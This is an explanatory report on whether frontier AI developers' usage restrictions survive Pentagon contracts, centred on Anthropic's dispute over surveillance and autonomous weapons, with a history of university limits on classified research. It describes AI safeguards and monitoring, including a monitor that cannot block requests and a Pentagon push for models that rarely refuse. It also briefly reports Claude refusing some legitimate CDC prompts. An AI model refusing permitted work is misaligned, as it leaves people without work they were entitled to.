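# Which usage restrictions survive when frontier AI developers contract with militaries

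## Kinds of usage restriction and how militaries buy AI

Companies that develop large AI models publish rules on how customers may use them. Armed forces now buy the same models for work ranging from logistics to intelligence analysis and target identification, and some of the uses they want conflict with those rules. A usage restriction is any limit a supplier places on how a customer may use its system, whether through a policy, a contract clause or the technology itself. Most of what is known about whether such restrictions survive comes from the United States, where lawsuits have put some of the terms on record.

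The best-documented dispute is between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. That fall, they were negotiating the deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

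On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that he said could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security, and it excludes the supplier from covered contracts. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the designation.

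Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. The two sides disagreed about who decides when the customer wants a lawful use that the supplier has declared a red line, meaning a use it will not allow under any contract.

### Five forms of restriction

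A company can rule out a use in five ways, which differ in who can undo the restriction and who would find out if somebody ignored it.

| Form | Who can change it | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement or published principle | The company, at any time | Staff and outsiders, once the work becomes known |
| Acceptable-use policy, a published list of permitted and forbidden uses | Normally the developer alone | The developer, if it can see how customers use the model; otherwise only the customer |
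| Contract clause | Both parties together, apart from changes the government may order by itself | The customer's own staff; the developer only if it has access or someone tells it |
| Technical control, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring | The developer, for as long as it trains or hosts the model | The user, when the model refuses; the developer, if it receives the logs |
| Refusal to sell | The company, unless a government compels it to supply | The company, if it can trace what its resellers do |

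The first two have proved easy to alter. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and a year later Google reversed its own published ban on AI for surveillance and for technologies meant to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Neither company needed a customer's consent to make these changes.

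A usage policy becomes a contract term when a customer agrees to it, which gives it some force. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second court case, describes a usage policy with a government addendum that applied when the Pentagon began using Claude. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners was less restrictive than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited the two uses in dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit": Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. A breach could therefore continue for as long as the people committing it did not disclose it.

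A usage restriction can name a forbidden use, as Anthropic wanted, or tie the limit to existing law and Pentagon policy, as OpenAI accepted in February 2026. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the second wording leaves the government to interpret the limit.

Technical controls are the only kind of restriction that can stop a use as it happens. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles and disables specific tasks, such as making biological or chemical weapons. The commercial version also has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, has much weaker safeguards. Its monitor assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot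 block anything. After delivery, Anthropic cannot alter the model or shut it down. The model stays the same, including any refusals Anthropic trained into it, until a new model replaces it.

Those refusals can also block work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to adjust the model's use to the agency's mission.

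OpenAI kept more control over its safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in February 2026 that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", Fortune (2026) reported. The term covers the trained refusals, classifiers (programs that flag or block certain requests) and monitoring that a developer runs around a deployed model. OpenAI says it deploys only through the cloud and can update its classifiers, so it could in principle notice a breach that Anthropic could not.

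Refusing to sell may be the firmest of the five restrictions for a small supplier with one product. It is harder with a general-purpose model, because defense contractors also build Claude into their products or use it to make them. A developer that refused to sell to the Pentagon would have to restrict those customers too. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also shows that a state may not accept a refusal if it wants the product badly enough.

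### Three routes to a military user

A developer's rights depend on whose contract covers the use, and a model can reach an analyst or an officer under three kinds.

The developer can sign directly with the Pentagon. For the largest AI models, the usual instrument has been the other transaction agreement, a defense contract outside the ordinary procurement rules. Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide for Pentagon purchasing staff, defines the prototype version as a tool for projects directly relevant to the military's mission effectiveness. Many federal contracting laws do not apply to it, and neither does the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. The parties have to write their own terms on disputes, termination and remedies, and Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, stresses that they have such rights only to the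 extent that they wrote them into the agreement. A developer with a scarce product can use that freedom to bargain for a prohibition, a right to withdraw or control of the hosting. If it doesn't secure these terms, few default rules protect it.

Many default terms in an ordinary procurement contract favor the buyer. The government may end the contract whenever it judges this to be in its interest, and it may order changes "within the general scope" of the work, as Anthropic set out in its brief. A contractor that objects must usually keep working and claim money afterwards.

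A direct agreement can also turn into an ordinary contract. When a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may award a follow-on production contract without a new competition, and the standard rules again apply to that award, according to a rule notice reproduced by Justia (2023). The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a non-AI example, a follow-on contract worth up to $96 million that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton received for wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners. An AI developer that wins a restriction at the prototype stage would need to get it written into the production contract too.

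The third route is through an integrator, a contractor that builds a developer's model into its own product and sells that product to the military. Claude reached classified networks this way, as part of the Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir. The integrator holds the contract with the Pentagon, and the developer has only a commercial agreement with the integrator. The developer's restrictions reach the user if the integrator passes them on, and any complaint has to go back through the integrator.

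One episode in the court record shows how awkward that can be. Officials took an Anthropic executive's comment to one of the Pentagon's software vendors as questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later cited the remark as evidence of hostility and argued that Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor plainly allowed the use. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

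A developer may sell to the government by several routes at once. By August 2025 Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon, supplied Claude Gov through partner platforms, and had arranged with the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, to offer it to all three branches. In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, whoever held the contract.

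### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for a range of military missions. The announcement (CDAO, 2025) also lists other channels through which the armed forces were already getting commercial models, including Maven and an Army workspace run on Ask Sage software.

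OpenAI's agreement dates from June 2025, a month before the joint announcement. It called for prototypes "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office and administrative work. The company said at the time that "all use cases must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). A developer could still present its own policy as the limit on a Pentagon contract at that point.

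The $200 million was the most the Pentagon might spend. It initially committed $1,999,998 each to OpenAI and Anthropic, about one percent of that maximum, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, an entry in a database of public contracts. By the end of March 2026, the commitment to OpenAI had grown by one dollar and the contract's end date had been extended by a year to June 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. Public records may miss classified spending, but the recorded sums are small for companies of this size, and the prospect of later work probably gave the Pentagon more leverage than the prototype money did.

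The terms were not public until The Intercept, a news outlet, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. All four agreements contain a two-way "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and where the technology is heading, comment on its AI strategy, and send engineers and policy experts to take part in crisis simulations. They also forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that having the companies make these forecasts is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do it instead.

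These are development partnerships, which involve much closer work than a software license. A document dated February 27, 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, argued that such closeness "casts some doubt" on the limits the companies profess, since all four had agreed to refine models for areas including "autonomous systems". That phrase could cover a supply drone, so it does not establish that any of them agreed to build a weapon that fires by itself. Her point about closeness is stronger, because a company whose engineers work alongside the users may find it harder to object to how they use its model, although it may also learn more about that use.

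The redactions cover the passages that would answer the most questions. The government blacked out the descriptions of work added in later versions of the agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also withheld the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February document. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so this is weak evidence that their contracts lack one.

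The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract version in which an unredacted sentence defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed contract but later withdrew that confirmation. The February 27 version has the same heading, but all the text beneath it is blacked out. The draft is fair evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but only the two organizations know what OpenAI agreed to under that heading.

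### Chronology

- **2018:** More than 3,000 Google employees sign a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon object-recognition program.
- **2024:** OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses.
- **November 2024:** Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services agree to bring Claude into secure government systems, according to R&D World.
- **July 14, 2025:** The Pentagon announces the four $200 million agreements.
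- **September 2025:** The Pentagon first asks Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", by the company's account.
- **January 9, 2026:** Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into all Pentagon AI contracts.
- **February 27, 2026:** Hegseth announces Anthropic's designation, and OpenAI announces a deal for classified networks.
- **May 1, 2026:** The Pentagon announces agreements with seven AI companies for its classified networks, as MLex's *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* records.
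- **August 27, 2026:** A federal court in California rules that one designation of Anthropic was unlawful.
- **September 11, 2026:** The Pentagon is set to move all classified work off Claude by October, reports Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
- **September 25, 2026:** The federal appeals court in Washington upholds a second designation, made under a different law.
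- **October 13, 2026:** Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

American universities have bargained with the same customer over classified research since the 1960s, long enough to see which of their limits lasted.

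## How universities negotiated limits on classified defense work

During the Vietnam War, students and professors at several American universities tried to restrict their institutions' military research. Much of it was classified, so only people with security clearances could see its methods or results. The critics wanted three kinds of limit, and often demanded all three in one list. A limit on secrecy rules out classified work, whatever it is for. A limit on place keeps such work off the campus but lets the university do it elsewhere. A limit on purpose, like each of Anthropic's two prohibitions, rules out certain uses, such as weapons, even when the researchers publish everything.

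A university could meet one of these demands and still give the supporters of another nothing they wanted. In 1969, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency for about $7.7 million over five years to build a computer system for behavioral-science data. The proposal promised open research, so a ban on classified work would not have applied to it. *Project CAM Exposed*, an activist pamphlet, still opposed the project, arguing that the system would help Washington suppress popular movements abroad and dismissing its formal openness as "a smokescreen for objective partiality".

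People also disagreed about who should decide. In *A Report from the Front*, an article about the dispute at MIT, Brooks (1973) asked whether control over research belonged to the faculty voting democratically, to administrators who consulted informally, or to everyone at the university, including clerical and custodial workers. The trustees at both MIT and Stanford eventually decided what happened to the large off-campus laboratories, and neither board did what the students or the faculty had asked for.

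### MIT's two special laboratories

MIT received $108 million a year from the Pentagon in the late 1960s, more than any other American university, according to *Universities*, a fall 1969 article in Time. Only $17 million of that paid for research on campus, most of it unclassified. The rest went largely to the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT called its special laboratories. The two accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969. They ran so independently that administrators had almost no control over which projects the laboratories took on.

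The engineer Charles Stark Draper built up the Instrumentation Laboratory from the 1930s. It specialized in inertial guidance, which steers a missile or spacecraft by measuring its motion on board, without outside signals. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a faculty committee's report on secrecy at MIT, traces the laboratory's work from wartime gunsights to the Polaris and Titan missiles. The armed forces paid for almost all of this work until 1961, when NASA hired the laboratory to design the guidance for the Apollo moon missions. Its funding then became about half civilian. NASA insisted that Apollo stay unclassified, although the project drew heavily on technology developed for the military. The laboratory's level of secrecy therefore depended partly on what its customer wanted.

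Lincoln Laboratory began with a 1950 Air Force request for help with air defense. MIT's president, James Killian, was reluctant to set up another big military laboratory so soon after the war, and he did not think MIT should do classified research on its Cambridge campus, where space was also short. MIT built the laboratory near Hanscom Field, outside the city, and moved classified work there from an electronics laboratory on campus. Lincoln's engineers then designed radar networks to warn of Soviet bombers. By the early 1950s, well before the protests over Vietnam, MIT had at least informally limited where it did classified work.

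Severance, the legal separation of a defense laboratory from its university, was also an old idea. MIT discussed altering or ending its ties with the two laboratories in 1956 and again in 1963, but changed nothing. In 1965, a committee reviewing its sponsored research warned about both laboratories' "natural tendency to expand" and said that their connection with teaching was becoming obscure. These complaints were about size and education, and the war led people to question the purpose of the research as well.

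### The 1969 protests and the Pounds Panel

A group of MIT faculty and students organized a one-day research stoppage on March 4, 1969, to urge scientists to turn from military technology to environmental and social problems. In April, radical students marched on the Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance system for the Navy's multiple-warhead Poseidon missile.

MIT's president, Howard Johnson, responded by appointing a Review Panel on Special Laboratories, which became known as the Pounds Panel, under William Pounds, dean of the management school. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Standing Committee on Special Laboratories records, 1969-1972*, Johnson asked it to assess what the laboratories meant for MIT's "prime responsibility for education and research" and for its service to the nation. The panel included faculty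 members, students and administrators, among them the linguist Noam Chomsky, a prominent opponent of the war, and senior people from the laboratories under review.

The panel published a first report in May 1969 and a final one in October. It made four recommendations:

- The laboratories and MIT should look for new projects that would balance the military ones.
- The laboratories should have more to do with teaching on campus.
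- They should work hard to reduce classification and the need for clearances.
- A standing committee should review what they did.

The panel accepted that some classified work might have to continue, but it wanted as little as possible. It objected especially to secret project descriptions, because they kept people at MIT from knowing even what kind of work the university was doing. The panel did not say where classified research should be allowed.

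The panel also said the laboratories should turn down "projects involving the actual development of a prototype weapons system", except in a grave national emergency. Time's reporter noted that the panel had not explained whether there would be time to develop a prototype once the emergency had begun.

Applying the limit was harder than agreeing on it. Every member thought that Poseidon, which had moved beyond basic research, was now improper for a university laboratory. Time reported that they split over the Instrumentation Laboratory's work on vertical takeoff and landing aircraft. The majority defended the work because such aircraft could carry passengers between cities and the project was far from a production prototype. Chomsky replied that the main use would be "repressing domestic insurgency" in countries under American influence. Both sides understood the project, but the majority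 judged it by how far it had progressed and Chomsky by what governments would probably do with the result. A limit on purpose requires someone to predict how a customer will use a technology that has several uses, and reasonable people with the same facts may predict differently.

The critics outside the panel were also divided. Moderate students and professors disliked the secrecy and thought the laboratories drew talent away from problems such as housing and pollution. Radicals wanted all war research at the laboratories to end, whether or not MIT owned them. Separating the laboratories from MIT could satisfy many of the moderates, but it would not meet the radicals' demand.

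On October 22, 1969, the faculty voted 450 to 11 to adopt the panel's recommendations on a trial basis. The two laboratories would provisionally stay with MIT and keep much of their defense work, but they had to seek government and private money for research on civilian and social problems, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969). Johnson said he was uncertain whether enough money could be found.

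### The attempt to convert the Instrumentation Laboratory

That same month, the Executive Committee of the MIT Corporation, the university's board of trustees, turned the limit on the purpose of research into an order barring new work on "systems intended for operational deployment as military weapons". The Corporation said that MIT would not necessarily change its role in advancing technology with defense applications, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*. The order ruled out new contracts to develop a missile but apparently still allowed research that might one day improve one.

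Draper objected publicly. He said he had nothing against a laboratory for urban problems, "but why tear down what we've already built up?" He thought defense research had a vital role, and he predicted that a lack of civilian funding would push some of his investigators to leave MIT for better-paid work elsewhere. His laboratory got about $27 million a year from the Pentagon, half its budget. Much of the other half came from Apollo, which had achieved its main goal that July, so the laboratory's existing civilian funding was not secure either.

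Draper retired as director, and MIT replaced him with Charles Miller, a civil engineer who had applied computer methods to city systems. His background suited the new policy, but there was too little money to carry it out. The Ford Foundation was about to give $1 million to help convert the laboratories, less than 4 percent of what the Pentagon paid the Instrumentation Laboratory in a single year. The November Action Coalition, a group of radical Boston-area organizations, obtained a private memo from Miller to Johnson about the grant and said the memo proved the conversion was a fraud. *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969) reports that Miller called this reading "totally wrong" and said time would prove him right. Administrators admitted that most of the civilian money would have to come from Washington, where the Nixon administration was cutting budgets.

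On May 20, 1970, about seven months after the faculty vote, Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory and keep Lincoln. He said that MIT could not remain responsible for the Instrumentation Laboratory under the trustees' directive. In *University and Military Research*, a case study first published in 1972, Nelkin (2019) places the decision at the end of a year of efforts to cope with dissent. The protests led MIT to consider the laboratory's future, but MIT gave it up because the directive took away the contracts it depended on.

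The outcome partly supports Draper's view. Civilian money did not arrive in time, and MIT lost enough by severing the laboratory that it is unlikely to have done so lightly. But seven months and a small foundation grant were too little to show whether a laboratory that had worked on Apollo could find civilian customers. It would have needed a sponsor willing to pay for several years of new work, and none had come forward.

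MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory because its research was "not so close to the hardware", as Albert Hill, MIT's vice president for research, explained in The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. MIT's limit was based on the stage of development, so it ruled out work on Poseidon's guidance system but allowed Lincoln to continue. A limit on helping the war in Vietnam would have covered Lincoln's work on a radar that could detect Viet Cong fighters through jungle foliage.

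In the same month, the faculty voted to appoint a standing committee on the special laboratories and have it report on multiple-warhead missiles and other classified research. MIT renamed the Instrumentation Laboratory after Draper in 1970 and spun it off as an independent nonprofit corporation on July 1, 1973 (Draper Laboratory, 1998). After that, the trustees' directive no longer applied to the laboratory, which continued to design missile guidance.

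### Stanford

Stanford's dispute over secret contracts began in May 1966, when faculty and students asked about their own campus after news of covert CIA contracts at other universities. The administration admitted that the CIA had paid the Stanford Electronics Laboratories for eight years to study electronic communications and surveillance. The laboratories also held classified contracts from the armed services. About fifty people picketed the administration's offices, arguing that secret contracts violated academic freedom (Leslie, 1993, *The Cold War and American Science*).

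The engineers answered that academic freedom also protected professors who chose to do classified work. Frederick Terman, who had done much to build up Stanford's electronics research, said that Harvard publicly banned classified research but let its professors do it as consultants or through joint programs with MIT. "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency," he said. William Rambo of the Electronics Laboratories said that there was little secrecy because virtually all the faculty there and a third of the students held security clearances. But the other two-thirds of the students could not see part of their own department's research.

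After a year of study, a faculty subcommittee reported in 1967 that it had found little evidence that secrecy had eroded academic values. It largely endorsed the existing arrangements, including the right of students to take part in classified work. The faculty reversed that position in 1969.

By then the main target was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit that Stanford had founded in 1946 to do contract research for regional industry. Commercial clients brought in too little money, and the university had to advance it about $600,000. SRI's next director sought military contracts and turned the losses into a surplus. By 1965, 82 percent of SRI's revenue came from the government, including about 64 percent from the military. In 1968, SRI's contract revenue was $64 million, compared with $76 million for the university itself. In 1969, SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts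 and Stanford held $16.4 million. SRI's projects included studies of land reform in Vietnam, counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand and chemical weapons.

A committee of faculty and students examined SRI's ties to Stanford and disagreed about its future. Most members wanted to sell SRI to itself with restrictive covenants, contract terms that would bind it after the sale. The covenants would have banned chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. Some members thought such moral terms were too vague to enforce and preferred to sell SRI for the best price and put the money to good use. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and change what it did, because any sale would let the research continue.

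On April 9, 1969, protesters occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where the university did most of its classified work, and held it for nine days. They used its print shop to publish their findings about the research. Around 8,000 people at an outdoor meeting then voted to commend the movement for drawing attention to the issue. The dean of engineering tried to prevent stricter rules by promising to accept no new classified contracts and to end the existing ones as fast as possible. But on April 24, the academic senate, the faculty's elected body, passed guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus.

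Under the new rule, about $2 million in classified contracts at the Electronics Laboratories no longer qualified. The rule also led one laboratory to close, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. SRI was nearby and had the necessary clearances, so for these staff the rule mostly changed where they did classified work rather than whether they did it.

Most of Stanford's military research was unaffected. In the fall, students compiled a file of about a hundred Pentagon contracts at the university and compared how professors and sponsors described them. The professors emphasized broad scientific questions, while the Pentagon's contract monitors emphasized a smaller set of military uses. The Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research was "in the eye of the beholder".

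On May 13, 1969, the trustees, who controlled SRI, rejected any limit on its purpose and voted to divest it without restrictions. They said only that they hoped an independent SRI would do more for society. They argued that special restraints would cripple a first-rate research organization, and that absorbing it into the university would go against the wishes of SRI's staff. SRI's employees had shown little sympathy for any restrictions. As a result, nobody found out whether covenants would have held once SRI was independent.

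The financial terms, presented in January 1970, were lenient. SRI would pay 1 percent of its gross operating revenue each year until it had paid $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, the payments would be $580,000 a year and would take about 43 years to complete. SRI separated from Stanford later that year. Stanford's faculty had won its limit on secrecy, but the university no longer had any power it might have used to stop counterinsurgency research at SRI, as the protesters wanted.

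### Other universities

The dispute at Columbia and Princeton was about their membership in the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which studied weapons and strategy for the Pentagon. MIT (1966) described IDA as a nonprofit sponsored by twelve universities, including MIT. Students who occupied buildings at Columbia in the spring of 1968 made ending the ties with IDA a central demand. The universities' governing boards could meet it with little sacrifice because they had no laboratory of their own to lose. IDA reorganized that year so that universities no longer sponsored it as institutions. Princeton had a further problem because one IDA division did secret work in a building beside the campus, and it stayed there for several more years. Neither the reorganization nor the division's eventual departure limited what IDA could study.

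Michigan's Willow Run Laboratories developed radar and other sensors for the military away from the main campus. Critics wanted the university out of classified and war-related research. In the early 1970s, the university's regents separated the laboratories from the university, and they became an independent nonprofit. As at MIT, the sponsor still needed the work and kept a supplier that could do it.

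When Cornell planned to sell the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory to EDP Technology, a company in Washington, D.C., New York's attorney general sued to stop the sale, arguing that the university had no right to transfer the laboratory to a profit-making business. The state's objection concerned the use of charitable property, and neither side sought a limit on weapons research. Cornell eventually won in court, but the sale fell through, and the laboratory became a public company called Calspan in 1972.

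The Johns Hopkins faculty was among several that reviewed secret research in the 1960s, according to *Scholars and Secrecy*, a press report from the period. The university's trustees nevertheless kept the Applied Physics Laboratory, a large Navy contractor, as a division with its own site well away from the Baltimore campus. Distance from students and teaching probably made the laboratory easier to defend, as it did for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, since Michigan's Willow Run and the Cornell laboratory were also off campus and their universities gave them up.

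### The campus rules that lasted

MIT's rule on classified research is the best documented, because Chan and colleagues reprinted successive versions of it. The rule began in wartime as a warning against secrecy and slowly became a presumption against classified work on campus.

| Edition | When MIT would accept classified or similarly restricted work |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Only for exceptional and important reasons |
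| 1952 | In a national emergency; in a long one, only for work of great national importance that others could not do better |
| 1961 | For work of great importance to the nation, a need that MIT expected to continue |
| 1966 | Only in the most exceptional circumstances, outside the two special laboratories |
| 1975 | With the provost's prior approval for each project, outside Lincoln |
| 1990 | As a general policy, not on campus; rare exceptions require both educational importance and a demonstrable national need |

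A great deal of secret research took place under the first four versions. "National emergency" covered much of the Cold War, and the 1961 text treated the need for secrecy as more or less permanent. After 1975, the provost was responsible for granting the same kind of exception and had to inform a faculty committee of every approval, but granted none between then and 2002.

MIT's Center for International Studies had already gone further on its own. In the 1960s, its professors concluded that secrecy was harming social science and decided to phase out their classified projects. The center dismantled its last room of classified files in 1972.

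The committee behind the 2002 report considered whether the attacks of September 11, 2001, justified a change. It decided to keep all classified work off campus and that no student should need a security clearance to write a thesis. The committee said that allowing such work "would inevitably create two separate classes of individuals on campus", as quoted by MIT News. It also thought that restricting the flow of results would damage national security by slowing the science that security depends on.

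The same committee was eager for MIT to do classified work off campus. It estimated that as many as 75 professors held clearances, mostly through government agencies, and it wanted MIT to hold clearances for those who needed them. Professors could use secret material at Lincoln or at Draper Laboratory, which would help keep the campus open. The committee recommended closer ties with Draper, which had been part of MIT until MIT severed it over weapons. Sheila Widnall, the committee's chair and a former secretary of the Air Force, testified that the committee was willing to see MIT do classified research "on all topics within MIT's expertise". That position included no limit on weapons like the one the trustees set in 1969.

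In 1984, the Pentagon proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict the publication of some unclassified findings. The presidents of MIT, Stanford and the California Institute of Technology told the White House that their universities would refuse such research if the terms took effect. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, supported them. A year later, the Reagan administration made it national policy to restrict fundamental research only by classifying it, except where the law required other controls.

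The universities had strong advantages in that dispute. They jointly threatened to withhold work that the Pentagon valued, and a National Academy of Sciences panel had just found that very little of the technology leaking to the Soviet Union came from universities. They also asked for a clear line between secret and open research, which the government could use as well. These advantages would not necessarily help a lone supplier that objected to a particular use.

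By 2002, the government was increasingly asking universities in its contracts to check their results for "sensitive" information before publication, without defining the word. MIT refused every such clause. Chan and colleagues reported that some professors also felt pressure to make unwritten agreements with sponsors, which might restrict results or influence the choice of research assistants. On rare occasions, the government had classified findings after the research was done, and sometimes took the work away from the professor who had produced it.

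MIT still generally prohibits classified research on campus, and the provost must approve any exception, according to its export compliance plan (MIT, 2025). This policy is less absolute than the 2002 committee wanted. Staff review proposals and contracts for restrictions on publication or access. If they cannot remove the restrictions, MIT declines the project or proposes it for somewhere off campus. Under *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support* (MIT, 2024), the institute also refuses contract clauses that would endanger its research environment, with the same rare exceptions. The vice president for research approves some departures from the open-access policy so that researchers can use export-controlled technology on campus.

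Lincoln remains part of MIT and does much of its work in secret. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoW Project Sponsor Guide* (2026) explains how Pentagon customers can order research under Air Force contracts issued in 2015 and 2025. Because Lincoln can take classified projects, the campus can turn them away with little disruption to the Pentagon, and professors who want to do such work have somewhere to go. MIT can also enforce the campus rule by itself, because it can check whether a contract requires clearances or restricts publication before signing it. At that stage, a university often can't tell whether a guidance system will end up in a weapon, and it may have no say by the time it finds out.

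Other universities have set different limits. Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) bars the university from accepting research that is classified or requires its staff to hold security clearances. The University of Minnesota is debating its limits again. Planners of a security research program there complained that an uncertain process for granting exceptions discouraged faculty from applying for restricted research, The Minnesota Daily reported in 2026. They acknowledged that such research could keep graduate students from writing up their work and disadvantage international students. Richard McGehee, a mathematics professor, opposed restricted research, making the older argument that a university's research should be open to the entire public.

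## The case for allowing any lawful use

The Pentagon's leaders and their supporters object when a company sells to the military but keeps the right to forbid some uses, which is different from declining work outright, as MIT does with classified work on its campus. They want every AI contract to allow "any lawful use", meaning that the customer may use the system for anything the law permits. Congress, the courts and elected officials would then set the limits, rather than the supplier.

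### Accountability, reliability and competition

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defended the Pentagon on grounds of democratic accountability the day after the California court ruled that one designation of Anthropic was unlawful. Joel Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. He wanted the terms of war left to "those most accountable to the American people" rather than to "profit-seeking corporations". Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can remove the executives who write a company's usage policy.

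Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a company that becomes part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Hegseth went further by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which would have taken away the option to decline. A person could accept Thayer's argument and still think the threat was wrong.

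Contract restrictions also need the government's agreement. When the Pentagon began using Claude under a policy that contained prohibitions, accountable officials had accepted those limits, much as they accept terms on price or delivery. They may have good reasons to refuse such terms, but a company does not take over their authority by proposing them. Thayer's point about dependence is harder to answer, because once contractors have built a model into military software, officials may no longer be free to drop its supplier.

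Commanders also need to know that a tool they plan around will work. The institute argued in its brief that a vendor able to withhold, alter or place conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Since Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude Gov after delivery, the military's main risks were a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model and the loss of the next version. Losing the next version would matter because Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and the military cannot meet that schedule unless developers keep cooperating.

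Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, told CNBC in May that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Buying from several suppliers reduces the harm any one of them can do by refusing. It also weakens the case for imposing the same clause on all of them, since the Pentagon could give a task that one supplier forbids to another that allows it. But switching is slow: in September, more than six months after Hegseth announced the designation, the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude.

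Hegseth put most weight on military competition. In his memo of January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he called military AI a race and told the department that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend). Michael agreed: "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If an adversary will use AI in any way that helps it win, a supplier's prohibition restrains only the American side.

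Hegseth did not estimate how much time or capability the military loses to a usage restriction. His argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Drones that pick their own targets may defeat drones that wait for an operator, but an adversary's monitoring of its own citizens gives the United States no military reason to monitor Americans. Some opponents of the Pentagon's standard accept the point about weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a March 2026 guest post by anonymous readers of the blog, rejects the standard but accepts that future wars will require some autonomous weapons. It describes certain missile defenses on Navy ships as clearly appropriate already.

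### The January 2026 strategy memo

Hegseth made the under secretary for acquisition responsible for adding the "any lawful use" language to the Pentagon's AI contracts. The 180-day deadline was July 8, 2026.

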